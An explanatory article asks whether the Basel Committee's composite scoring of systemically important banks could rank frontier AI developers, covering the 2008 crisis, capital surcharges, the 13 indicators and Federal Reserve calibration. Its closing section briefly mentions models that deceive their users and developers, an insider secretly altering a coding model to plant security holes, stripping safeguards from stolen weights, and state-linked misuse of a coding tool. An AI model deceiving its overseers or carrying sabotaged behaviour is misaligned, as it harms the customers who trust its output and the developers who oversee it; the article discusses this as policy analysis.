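# Scoring AI developers for systemic importance: what the Basel method for global banks offers

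## What is a systemically important firm, and why apply the idea to AI developers?

A systemically important firm is one whose failure would seriously harm people other than its owners. The idea comes from banking. Since 2011 an international body of regulators has published a yearly list of the banks whose collapse would do the most damage worldwide, and banks on the list must get more of their funding from shareholders than other banks do. The regulators choose these banks mainly by a composite score, a single number that combines several measurements. Legislators, central bankers and legal scholars now ask whether some technology companies, including those that build the most capable AI systems, belong in a similar class.

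### Lehman Brothers and the rescues of 2008

Most companies can fail without much harm to outsiders. When a restaurant chain closes, the shareholders lose their stake, the lenders lose some of their money, and diners eat somewhere else. A large bank's failure can do wider harm because other firms treat its promises to pay like cash.

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, with more than $600 billion of debts. One of its many lenders was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, which is a pool of short-term loans that savers use much like a bank account. The fund had put $785 million into Lehman's short-term IOUs. This was a little over 1% of its assets, but the loss was enough that the fund announced the next day that its shares were worth less than the dollar customers had paid for each. Within a week, savers pulled about $300 billion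 out of other funds. Most of these savers had never dealt with Lehman and could not easily check what their own fund held. Those funds had been lending to ordinary companies to cover wages and supplies, so those companies began to have trouble borrowing too.

That Tuesday, the day after the government let Lehman fail, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had guaranteed large amounts of debt held by other institutions. By Friday the Treasury had promised to guarantee money market funds, and on October 3 Congress authorized $700 billion to stabilize the financial system.

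A firm in AIG's position is usually called "too big to fail", meaning that a government would consider the consequences of its failure so bad that it would pay to prevent them. Soyantar (2025), in *The Rise of Tech Companies and Global Financial Stability Risks*, traces the phrase to the 1984 rescue of the American bank Continental Illinois. The phrase is slightly misleading, since size was only part of the trouble in 2008. Lehman's debt to the Reserve Primary Fund was tiny by Wall Street standards, but the panic spread because of who held it.

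### Bank capital, externalities and moral hazard

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, who have no right to get it back. The bank uses it, along with borrowed money, to pay for its loans and investments. A bank with $100 of assets, $95 of debts and $5 of capital can lose $5 before its lenders lose anything. If it loses $6, it can no longer repay its lenders in full. At the end of 2007 Lehman had about $31 of assets for each $1 of capital, so a fall of little more than 3% in the value of those assets would have wiped out its shareholders.

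A bank might run itself that way partly because of what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no say in the decision that caused it. Lehman's shareholders could lose no more than their stake, and they did not consider the savers and employers further down the chain. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision says in *Global systemically important banks* that a choice that is rational for one bank can be bad for the system, because the bank does not count the harm to others.

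Moral hazard, the extra risk that someone takes because somebody else will bear the loss, makes this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank with $5 of capital can make a bet that gains $10 half the time and loses $15 the other half. The bet loses $2.50 on average. But the shareholders can lose only their $5, so they gain $2.50 on average and have a reason to take it. When the bet fails, the lenders bear the other $10 of the loss.

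Lenders who expect the government to repay them have little reason to charge a higher interest rate or take their money elsewhere, as they would if they expected to bear that loss themselves. An expected rescue therefore does harm even in years when no rescue takes place. The Basel Committee lists the effects as more risk-taking, weaker market discipline and an unfair advantage over competitors, and adds that all of these raise the chance of trouble later.

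If the same bank has $15 of capital, its shareholders bear all of a $15 loss. They would lose an average of $2.50 on the bet, so they turn it down. Extra capital therefore absorbs losses after they happen and also changes which risks the owners want to take.

### What the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board do

Two international bodies share the work on large banks. The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland. It writes minimum standards for banks, including how much capital they need. The standards have no legal force until member countries put them into their own rules. The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate finance ministries, central banks and regulators.

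The Basel Committee tries to make the largest banks less likely to fail by requiring them to hold more capital. The FSB leads the work on better arrangements for rescuing a bank or winding it down in an orderly way, so that a failure does less damage. It also publishes the annual list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, which it settles with national authorities in consultation with the Basel Committee. The score behind the list covers five categories: a bank's size, its ties to other financial institutions, how hard its services are to replace, its complexity and its activity across borders.

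The Basel Committee's reason for doing this internationally is that the failure of a bank with business in dozens of countries hurts people whose own government never supervised it. The same reason applies fairly well to AI developers, since they also sell to customers in other countries.

### Four terms from the AI industry

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. A **frontier AI developer** is a company that trains models that are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are clear examples in late 2026. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

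**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. It excludes the operations that the finished model performs for its users. For the most common type of model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 that the company had delayed the first and longest stage of training its next model until January. The operations in that stage will count toward the model's training compute.

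A model has **open weights** if its developer publishes the parameters so anyone can download, run and modify it. Amazon did this with its model Ergo on December 1, 2026, as the newsletter The Rundown AI reported. Downloaded copies would keep working even if the developer closed.

A **downstream deployer** is a company that builds a product or service on a model that someone else developed. Regulators have considered one example, a trading firm that runs its strategies on another company's model. In a speech on November 16, 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed traders who rely on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

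### Why people make the comparison now

In the first week of August 2026, Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail, as reported in *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Schmid thought the industry had grown large enough for policymakers to discuss it as an economy-wide issue, and suggested comparing the wave of spending with earlier booms. He was raising a question, not presenting a finding or proposing regulation. In a prepared speech from the same week, published by the Kansas City Fed, AI comes up mainly as a cause of inflation, because the building boom has pushed up the price of chips, computer hardware and construction.

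On October 28, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters presented a resolution opposing federal rescues of AI companies and of financial institutions that become insolvent by investing in them. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) describes the resolution as nonbinding, meaning it would record Congress's position without changing the law. Insolvent developers would go through ordinary bankruptcy, either restructuring their debts or selling assets to repay creditors. Waters explicitly drew a parallel with 2008.

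Senator Adam Schiff of California followed on November 19 with a *Wall Street Journal* article, "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail". In a short summary, Schiff (2026) warned of a systemic risk to the economy and called on Congress to make clear that taxpayers would not fund a bailout. Four days later, Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) relayed a report that he would introduce a resolution to that effect, the first by a senator.

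The debts are the most concrete part of the worry. In the November speech, Barr said AI companies had more than $3 trillion in obligations outside their balance sheets, and that these had grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). These obligations are commitments to pay that do not yet appear in the accounts as debt, such as a long lease on a data center still under construction. Barr was partly concerned that more complex financing makes it harder for investors to tell who would bear a loss. The $3 trillion is a combined total for AI companies, so it does not measure how much damage the failure of any one of them would do.

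Financial ties between the companies also matter. Chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers hold stakes in each other, as Stanciuc notes, and are also each other's customers. If a developer promised to rent computing power for ten years, and a cloud provider borrowed on the strength of that promise to build data centers, then failed developer payments would leave the cloud provider still owing the loan but no longer receiving the rent. A chipmaker that had invested in the developer would lose its stake if the developer failed, and then lose orders from the cloud provider. This is close to the pattern of 2008, though shareholders cannot demand their money back overnight the way savers in a money market fund could.

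The evidence is weaker for the other two grounds for the comparison, which are that AI has few suppliers and that many businesses depend on them. EconoTimes reported that Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, has named concentrated technology providers as a risk to financial stability. Soyantar, an investment banker, argues in an opinion piece that payment systems and trading venues already rely on AI to authorize and carry out transactions, but doesn't measure how much. Reuters reported in *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report named AI as a salient risk. They pointed to cyberattacks, complex financing and a slowdown in AI earnings that drags down the stock market.

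All of those fears could come true without any particular developer failing. So could Barr's warning about trading, that many firms using similar models might all sell at once. Schmid also asked about a sector, whereas Schiff wrote about companies. A ranking of firms can only help with the risks that come from individual firms, and it is not yet clear how large a share of the problem they are.

A promise never to rescue anyone is also unsatisfying. It is easy to make beforehand but hard to keep when a firm is failing, as the week of Lehman's failure suggests. If lenders do not believe the promise, the moral hazard remains. Even if they do, the people who depend on the failed company still get hurt. After 2008, regulators identified the banks whose failure would do the most harm and put extra requirements on them in advance.

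### An earlier proposal, about Facebook

Schmid and Schiff both focus on financial harm. An older version of the idea concerns the harm a technology company can cause people just by shutting down. In *What if Facebook goes down?*, Öhman and Aggarwal (2020) proposed a category of "systemically important technological institutions". They modeled it on the systemically important financial institution, a class that is broader than the G-SIBs and covers firms whose failure would damage the rest of the financial system and the wider economy.

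Öhman and Aggarwal base their case on what they call dependent communities. Facebook had 2.6 billion monthly users in April 2020, and in some countries it had become almost the same thing as the internet. In Laos, for example, Google had not yet properly indexed the national language, and people used Facebook in place of the web. When Facebook changed how it ranked posts, some news outlets reportedly lost more than half of their traffic overnight. Öhman and Aggarwal infer that a sudden closure would do far more harm. A slow decline might do little harm, because people would have time to move elsewhere.

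Öhman and Aggarwal thought Facebook was highly unlikely to go bankrupt. They worried more that a solvent company would close an unprofitable service while whole communities still relied on it, and they noted that the most dependent communities tended to be in the least profitable regions. They also left out the losses of creditors and shareholders, because these are much the same when any large company closes. Schmid asks about almost exactly the losses they left out.

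They based their remedy on the rules for banks and public utilities, and included plans for failure and powers to keep essential services running. They presented it as a starting point and conceded that the analogy with banks has evident limits. Werbach and Zaring later took the idea further in *Systemically Important Technology*, proposing a formal process for designating "systemically important network institutions" and a council to oversee them. Neither proposal was designed for AI developers, but the argument from dependence applies to them too, because even a financially healthy developer can leave its downstream deployers without a working product by withdrawing a model.

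A developer might matter because of what it owes or because of who relies on its models, and the developer that ranks highest on one may not rank highest on the other. Training compute measures neither directly. Revenue gives some indication of how much customers use a developer's models, but little indication of how easily they could switch to another developer. The Basel Committee faced a similar difficulty with banks and chose to combine several measurements into one score. No authority has published such a score for AI developers. Which developers should carry the heaviest duties, and could a composite score identify them better than a single number such as compute or revenue?

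## How does the Basel score turn a bank's data into a capital surcharge?

The Basel Committee calculates each large bank's share of 13 worldwide totals, such as all the payments that large banks send in a year, and averages those shares into one score. A bank that scores 130 points or more normally goes on the list of G-SIBs. Every further 100 points moves it up a bucket, a band of scores with its own level of extra capital.

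The full rules are in *SCO40 Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the Basel Committee's rulebook. The Committee agreed on this version of the method in July 2018 and first used it in the end-2021 assessment, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). Details may soon change because on October 16, 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window dressing, in which banks lower their reported figures around the measurement date, and opened a consultation on the method itself.

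### Which banks the Committee scores

The Committee uses a sample of large banks to represent the global banking sector. The sample includes the 75 largest banks by total exposures, a broad measure of what a bank has lent, invested or promised to lend. It also includes the previous year's G-SIBs, unless supervisors agree on a compelling reason to leave one out, and any bank that a national supervisor adds. The sample for the end of 2024 had nearly 80 banks, including 19 from China and 12 from the United States, according to *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, the Basel Committee's web page with the data behind the scores.

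Even this method starts with a single number, total exposures, which largely determines which banks must report the full set of data. The composite score applies only after that. A bank outside the top 75 might be missed even though it handles a great many payments, and a supervisor's power to add banks would help in that case. Training compute could similarly determine which AI developers must report, without determining which ones rank highest.

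Banks outside the sample with more than €200 billion of exposures must publish the same 13 figures, but the Committee does not score these banks or include their figures in the totals. *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026) found that raising the threshold to €350 billion would shrink this group by 60%.

The figures cover the whole banking group, so a bank cannot lower its score by moving business into a subsidiary. Most banks report their position as of December 31, but Japanese and Indian banks use March 31 and Canadian banks use October 31. The Basel Committee's 59-page *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) tell banks what to count for the latest round.

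### Five categories and 13 indicators

Each of the five categories counts for 20% of the score and reflects a different reason a bank's failure might hurt outsiders. Size matters because other banks cannot quickly take over a very large bank's business, and because its failure is more likely to damage confidence in the rest of the system. When a bank with a lot of business abroad fails, the harm spreads to more countries, and governments have a harder time coordinating to wind it down. Complexity counts because a complicated bank takes more time and money to wind down.

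Interconnectedness covers the contracts through which trouble spreads from one financial firm to another. The IOUs that Lehman sold to the Reserve Primary Fund would count under securities outstanding. But that indicator only adds up how much a bank has issued and does not record who holds the securities, which was what mattered in Lehman's case.

Substitutability is how easily customers could get the same service elsewhere. The Committee measures this indirectly, through a bank's share of a service such as the safekeeping of securities. It reasons that a dominant provider's customers would have more trouble finding a replacement. That seems reasonable, though two banks with the same market share could have customers who differ a lot in how quickly they can leave.

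The table shows all 13 indicators, with the sample totals that the Committee published for the end of 2024.

| Category | Indicator | What it counts | Weight | Sample total (€ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Loans, investments and commitments to lend | 20% | 112.3 |
| Cross-border activity | Cross-jurisdictional claims | What people and firms abroad owe the bank | 10% | 26.5 |
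| | Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | What the bank owes abroad | 10% | 21.8 |
| Interconnectedness | Intra-financial system assets | What other financial firms owe the bank | 6.67% | 11.3 |
| | Intra-financial system liabilities | What the bank owes other financial firms | 6.67% | 11.1 |
| | Securities outstanding | The bank's own bonds, short-term IOUs and shares | 6.67% | 20.2 |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | Securities the bank looks after for customers | 6.67% | 227.9 |
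| | Payments activity | Payments the bank sends during the year | 6.67% | 3,448.9 |
| | Underwriting | New shares and bonds the bank helps others sell | 3.33% | 9.1 |
| | Trading volume | Securities the bank buys and sells during the year | 3.33% | 242.7 for bonds and similar debt, 250.9 for shares and other securities |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | Face value of privately negotiated contracts whose payments depend on a price or interest rate | 6.67% | 715.9 |
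| | Level 3 assets | Assets with no visible market price, which the bank values by its own estimates | 6.67% | 0.76 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | Securities the bank trades or may sell early | 6.67% | 4.4 |

Indicators in the same category have equal weight, except in substitutability, where the 2018 revision moved half of underwriting's weight to a new indicator, trading volume. A large bank's failure could disrupt both underwriting, which helps companies sell new securities, and trading, which helps investors sell securities they already own. The revision also brought insurance subsidiaries into six indicators, because only some countries had been including them in banks' figures.

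The Basel Committee uses a weighted average, which anyone with the data can check, though it is cruder than a statistical model that estimates how much each bank adds to the risk of a crisis. In a footnote to the December 2019 edition of *SCO40 Global systemically important banks*, the Committee judged that such models were at a very early stage and might miss some of what makes a bank systemically important.

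### From euros to points

Every indicator goes through the same calculation:

**Indicator score = bank's amount ÷ sample total × 10,000**

The score expresses a bank's share of the sample total in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures gets 300 points for size.

The Committee then averages the indicator scores within each category. In substitutability, where the weights differ, the average works out as:

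**Substitutability = (2 × custody + 2 × payments + underwriting + trading volume) ÷ 6**

The Committee caps this category at 500 points, because it had affected some banks' scores more than the Committee intended. The final score is the plain average of the five categories, to the nearest whole point:

**Final score = (size + cross-border activity + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity) ÷ 5**

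Because the sample totals differ so much, a euro adds far more to a bank's score under some indicators than under others. With the end-2024 totals, a bank would need about €56 billion of additional exposures to gain one point on its final score through the size category, but only about €1.1 billion of additional Level 3 assets, which are hard to value, because the whole sample holds only €756 billion of them. A bank that wanted a lower score would therefore need to shrink much less if it sold Level 3 assets than if it reduced all its business evenly.

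Scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with a bank's own decisions. Banks convert their figures into euros at exchange rates that the Committee publishes, so a bank that does most of its business at home may score lower when its home currency falls. Because each score is a share of a total, every other bank's score also changes slightly when one bank corrects its data.

The Committee publishes the sample totals, the thresholds and each bank's 13 figures so that banks, regulators and investors can see how a bank's choices would affect its score. A bank can also use them to work out fairly closely how far it is from the next bucket.

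### The Basel Committee's example bank

The December 2019 edition includes a complete calculation for a hypothetical bank. It uses made-up sample totals and the older set of 12 indicators, which leaves out trading volume. All amounts are in billions of euros.

| Category | Indicator | Bank | Sample total | Indicator score | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2,000 | 80,000 | 250 | 250 |
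| Interconnectedness | Intra-financial system assets | 300 | 10,000 | 300 | 208.3 |
| | Intra-financial system liabilities | 100 | 8,000 | 125 | |
| | Securities outstanding | 200 | 10,000 | 200 | |
| Substitutability | Payments activity | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 500 | 836.7, capped at 500 |
| | Assets under custody | 20,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | |
| | Underwriting | 5 | 5,000 | 10 | |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | 30,000 | 800,000 | 375 | 391.7 |
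| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 200 | 5,000 | 400 | |
| | Level 3 assets | 40 | 1,000 | 400 | |
| Cross-border activity | Cross-jurisdictional claims | 150 | 20,000 | 75 | 62.5 |
| | Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | 100 | 20,000 | 50 | |

The five category scores add up to 1,412.5. Dividing by five gives 282.5, which the Committee rounds up to 283. That puts the bank in bucket 2, with a surcharge of 1.5%.

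The 13-indicator method would give this bank the same score, provided it has no insurance business. Its custody and payments scores alone bring the substitutability category to 833 points, well over the cap, so its trading volume would not change the result.

The bank holds only 2.5% of the sample's exposures but looks after a fifth of all the securities in custody. It would score 62.5 points and be left off the list if a regulator considered only its business abroad, but 392 points, which would put it in bucket 3, if the regulator considered only its complexity. The composite score is between the two. It may not be right, but it depends much less on which single measurement the regulator chooses.

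### Buckets, surcharges and the list of November 2026

The FSB released its latest list on November 25, 2026 (Yicai Global, *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets*, 2026). The list contains the same 29 banks as the year before. Most of the names in the table come from a longer report in Chinese, 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
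|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG), Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

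The surcharge is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. A bank in bucket 2, where the surcharge is 1.5%, needs €15 billion more capital from shareholders if it has €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. The general Basel rules already require every bank to have 7% in normal times (a 4.5% minimum plus a 2.5% buffer), so this bank needs 8.5%.

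Extra points don't raise a bank's surcharge unless they move it into a higher bucket. The same bank could go from 230 to 329 points and its surcharge would stay at 1.5%. One more point would raise the surcharge to 2%, and the bank would need another €5 billion of capital. Banks near a threshold therefore have a strong reason to watch their year-end figures.

The Committee deliberately keeps the top bucket empty. If JPMorgan were in the highest bucket, it could become even more important to the system without facing a higher surcharge. Because bucket 5 exists, a score of 530 would raise JPMorgan's surcharge by one percentage point, twice the step between the lower buckets. If a bank crosses that line, the Committee will add another bucket with the same width and a higher surcharge.

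Only two banks changed buckets in 2026. BNP Paribas moved from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and MUFG moved from bucket 2 to bucket 1. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) reported that BNP Paribas's surcharge rises to 2% and MUFG's falls to 1%. According to the FSB, changes in the banks' own business largely explain the moves, and complexity contributed most to the changes in scores. The FSB had also named complexity in 2025. Complexity may contribute most because a bank can change its trading positions much faster than the size of its loan book.

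An increase in a bank's surcharge takes effect in the January fourteen months after the list comes out, which gives the bank time to raise capital or shrink. BNP Paribas has until January 1, 2028 to meet its higher requirement, so its new surcharge will start two years after the date of the figures used to calculate it. A decrease takes effect immediately unless the national authority delays it.

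Besides the capital surcharge, G-SIBs must hold enough debt that can absorb losses if they fail, take part in planning for their own failure, and meet stricter expectations from supervisors about how they manage risk.

### When supervisors overrule the score

Supervisors can add a bank to the list even if it scores below 130, and can put a bank in a different bucket from the one that matches its score. The Committee allows this only in exceptional cases and requires well-documented, verifiable evidence. Supervisors must base their case on how much harm the bank's failure would do, not on how likely that failure is. They also cannot argue that their country is especially good at winding banks down.

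The evidence can include figures that banks report but that do not enter the score, as well as facts that are hard to quantify. The Committee's example of such a fact is a major restructuring of a bank's operations.

The order of the steps limits bargaining, because anyone who wants an exception has to argue against a result that has already been calculated. The Committee first collects the data and supervisors' comments, then calculates every score and bucket mechanically. Supervisors can propose changes only after that, and a proposal must make a material difference to a specific bank, such as changing its surcharge. The Committee then sends its recommendations to the FSB.

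A home supervisor, the authority in the country where the bank has its headquarters, needs a stronger justification to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it. Authorities in other countries need a stronger justification to raise the requirement than to lower it, and they must also take into account the views of the home supervisor and of the main countries where the bank operates.

The Committee explains this by saying that it sets minimum standards. That fits the rule on home supervisors, since a country is always free to be stricter with its own banks than the minimum, but it fits the rule on other supervisors less well. Both rules require the most evidence when a proposal suits the authority making it, and a likelier reason for them is that each side has an interest in the outcome. A home supervisor may want to spare a major domestic bank the cost of extra capital, and a foreign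 one may want to impose that cost on a competitor of its own banks.

The same conflict would arise with AI developers, but it would be more one-sided. The G-SIBs are headquartered in several countries, so most of the influential governments are home supervisors for some banks and outsiders for others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American. If an AI score copied the Basel rule, the United States would need stronger evidence to lower the ranking of any of the three, and every other government would need stronger evidence to raise one.

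## Should a ranking measure how bad a failure would be, or how likely it is?

The Basel score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do. It doesn't estimate how likely the bank is to fail, so a bank with a low score isn't necessarily safe. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, pointed out in a letter to the Federal Reserve that Credit Suisse had the lowest surcharge, 1%, just before it collapsed in March 2023. JPMorgan Chase had a much higher score and survived.

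### Why the Basel Committee leaves out probability

Lenders call what they would lose if a borrower stopped paying "loss given default". The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision widens the term to mean what the global financial system and the wider economy would lose if a bank failed. The Committee says it is concerned with externalities, especially those that cross borders, and their size depends on what happens after a bank fails.

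Two other good reasons support the choice, though the Committee doesn't spell them out. First, the ordinary capital rules already respond to risk, because they use risk-weighted assets. Second, if the score gave credit for safety, a bank with a high score would raise capital, become safer, get a lower score, and then qualify to drop the capital that had made it safe.

Probability is also hard to measure for these banks. *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge* (Jiron, Passmore and Werman, 2021) says that data on defaulted G-SIBs do not exist, partly because governments or merger partners tend to step in before a default. This later happened with Credit Suisse, when the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy it.

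### How the Federal Reserve connects impact and probability

An impact score is enough to rank banks. To work out how much extra capital each bank needs, a regulator has to bring probability back in. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, a white paper from 2015, does this by starting from the expected loss:

**Expected loss = loss if the bank fails × probability that it fails**

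The Federal Reserve says that a chance of failure that is acceptable for an ordinary bank may be too high for a systemically important one. Under its rule, a G-SIB should have the same expected loss as a reference bank, a large bank that falls just short of being systemically important.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference bank has a 0.4% chance of failing in any year and that its failure would cost outsiders $100 billion. The expected loss is $400 million a year. If a G-SIB's failure would cost four times as much, $400 billion, its annual chance of failing has to be a quarter of the reference bank's, 0.1%, for the expected loss to be the same.

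The next step is to find out how much capital that takes. The Federal Reserve looked at the yearly profits and losses of the 50 largest American banks from 1987 to 2014, as a percentage of their risk-weighted assets, and fitted a curve to the worst 5% of results:

**Return = 2.18 × ln(p) − 4.36**

Here ln is the natural logarithm and p is the percentage of results that were at least that bad. When p is 1, the logarithm is zero, so about 1% of results were losses of at least 4.36% of risk-weighted assets.

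In the model, a bank fails when a loss brings its capital down from k to some failure point f. The curve then gives the chance of failure, in percent:

**p(k) = e^((f − k + 4.36) ÷ 2.18)**

If the bank adds a surcharge of s percentage points, everything except s cancels out when the new probability is divided by the old one:

**p(k + s) ÷ p(k) = e^(−s ÷ 2.18)**

This ratio has to equal the reference bank's loss divided by the G-SIB's loss, which gives the surcharge:

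**s = 2.18 × ln(G-SIB's loss ÷ reference bank's loss)**

For a bank with four times the impact, the surcharge is 2.18 × ln(4), or about 3.0 percentage points. Each halving of the probability of failure requires about 1.5 more percentage points of capital, whatever the bank's starting level.

Nobody can observe the two losses, so the Federal Reserve uses scores in their place and assumes that doubling the score doubles the damage. It thinks the damage probably grows faster than that, because a bigger forced sale of assets pushes prices down further. With a reference score of 130, the Basel cutoff, a bank that scores 520 would need the full 3.0%, while Basel requires 2.5%.

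The result depends heavily on the choice of reference bank. The Federal Reserve considered four. The table shows what each would have meant for JPMorgan, which then scored 473, and State Street, which scored 146. The ranges reflect statistical uncertainty in the 2.18 estimate.

| Reference bank | Its score | Surcharge for JPMorgan | Surcharge for State Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank with $50 billion of assets | 3 | 9.6–12.4% | 7.4–9.6% |
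| A bank with $250 billion of assets | 23 | 5.7–7.4% | 3.5–4.5% |
| The highest-scoring American bank that is not a G-SIB | 51 | 4.2–5.5% | 2.0–2.6% |
| A hypothetical bank right at the cutoff | 130 | 2.5–3.2% | 0.2–0.3% |

The Federal Reserve chose the last option, partly to match the international standard. But the gap between the two banks is almost the same in every row. The reference bank determines how much extra capital all G-SIBs need and does not affect their order. An authority could therefore rank AI developers by impact before anyone agreed on how safe the highest-ranked ones must be.

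### Are the surcharges too small?

Federal Reserve economist Passmore and co-author von Hafften (2019) concluded that Basel's surcharges should rise by 3 to 8.25 percentage points, and by even more for banks that rely on short-term funding (borrowed money that lenders can soon demand back). They think the Basel framework underestimates the chance that a large bank fails, ignores short-term funding, and leaves out too many banks.

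The earlier summary *Are Basel's Capital Surcharges for Global Systemically Important Banks Too Small?* (Passmore and von Hafften, 2017) argues that some banks scoring below 130 may belong on the list, because the score is an imprecise measure of importance. To be 95% confident of including every G-SIB, they lowered the reference score from 130 to 52. That change alone would add 2.0 points to every surcharge under the Federal Reserve's formula. By their best estimate, the banks in the Basel sample would have needed at least €175 billion more capital in 2015 to survive a crisis like that of 2007 to 2009 without bailouts.

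Their answer varies a lot with how much one trusts the other reforms made since the crisis. Basel requires a capital surcharge of 2.5% for a bank in bucket 4. For such a bank with little short-term funding, the optimistic estimate was 4% and the pessimistic one 12.75%. For a similarly funded bank in the lowest bucket, the optimistic estimate was 1%, the same as Basel's requirement. The 2019 version also warns that a full analysis of the reforms might produce different results.

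Banks' trade groups cite those reforms to argue for lower surcharges. *Five Questions for the Federal Reserve on the GSIB Surcharge* (Campbell, Covas and Nelson) accepts the Federal Reserve's framework but argues that surcharges should be about 1.5 percentage points lower, because G-SIBs now have more long-term debt that can absorb losses and more assets they can sell quickly. The Financial Services Forum (2025), which represents the largest American banks, estimates the effect of the debt alone. It assumes that the debt lowers the chance of failure by 30% and the loss from a failure by 10%, so the expected loss falls to 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of what it was. Under the 2015 formula, this would lower the surcharge by about 1.0 percentage point.

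That calculation holds if the 30% and 10% are right, but there is little experience to test them against. Credit Suisse had to meet the rules on loss-absorbing debt and plan for its own failure, but it still needed emergency loans from the central bank, a government guarantee and a forced sale.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed the same month, is harder for the trade groups to explain. It would have scored only about 19 points, yet the US government used an emergency exception to protect its uninsured depositors. Better Markets argues that if the reference bank is the most important bank a government would let fail, the reference bank's score can be no higher than 19. It estimates that JPMorgan's surcharge under the Basel method would then be between 5.4% and 6.8%. (The 2015 formula with its central value gives 6.9%.) The argument is strong on the framework's own terms, but several banks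 were in trouble that month, and the government might not have stepped in at a calmer time.

American policy has been moving toward lower surcharges. The United States calculates a second score for its G-SIBs, which replaces substitutability with short-term funding and usually produces the higher surcharge. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed dividing most of the weights in that score by 1.2, arguing that economic growth had raised scores without a matching increase in risk (*Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)*, 2026). The Bank Policy Institute and Financial Services Forum (2026) had long called the 2015 rule flawed for the same reason. According to Better Markets, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a House committee in June that the choice of 2019 as the starting year was a compromise among Board members.

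This dispute would be hard to settle with data. Jiron and colleagues note that Basel has no explicit formula for the probability of failure and that nobody has tied the score to a measurable loss. They propose a method that does both, but they set one version of it to keep surcharges in the current range, so that version can't show whether that range is right.

### Four ways an AI developer could harm outsiders

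The Basel method deals with one event, a bank that can no longer operate. An AI developer could harm outsiders in at least four ways, which differ in who gets hurt and why.

The developer could become insolvent. Its lenders, investors and suppliers would then lose money, and some might get into financial trouble themselves. But its customers might not notice much at first, because a bankrupt company can often keep operating while it restructures or looks for a buyer.

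A model could also become unavailable, through a long outage or because the developer withdraws it. This can happen even if the developer is solvent, as in Öhman and Aggarwal's worry about Facebook. In August 2025, OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, and brought it back for paying users within days after complaints. The removal was an inconvenience for most people, but losing a model would be much worse if hospitals or payment companies had built their systems on it and had no replacement ready.

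The bank concept fits both of these events fairly well. The harm comes from the company no longer paying its debts or providing its service, so the amount of harm depends on how much the company owes and how many people rely on it. The Basel method measures roughly these things for banks.

Someone could steal a model or tamper with it without interrupting the service. A thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks, and the damage would depend on what the model can do, however few customers the developer has. But if an insider secretly altered a coding model so that it left security holes in the software it wrote, the damage would grow with the number of customers, and their continued trust in the model would make it worse. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives sabotage by insiders and the handling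 of secret algorithms as examples of risks that regulators would miss if they looked only at the properties of models.

Finally, a model could cause harm because people misuse it or because it behaves badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan list large cyberattacks, biological weapons, and systems that deceive their users and developers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic had discovered the campaign in mid-September, the same month it announced an investment valuing the company at $183 billion.

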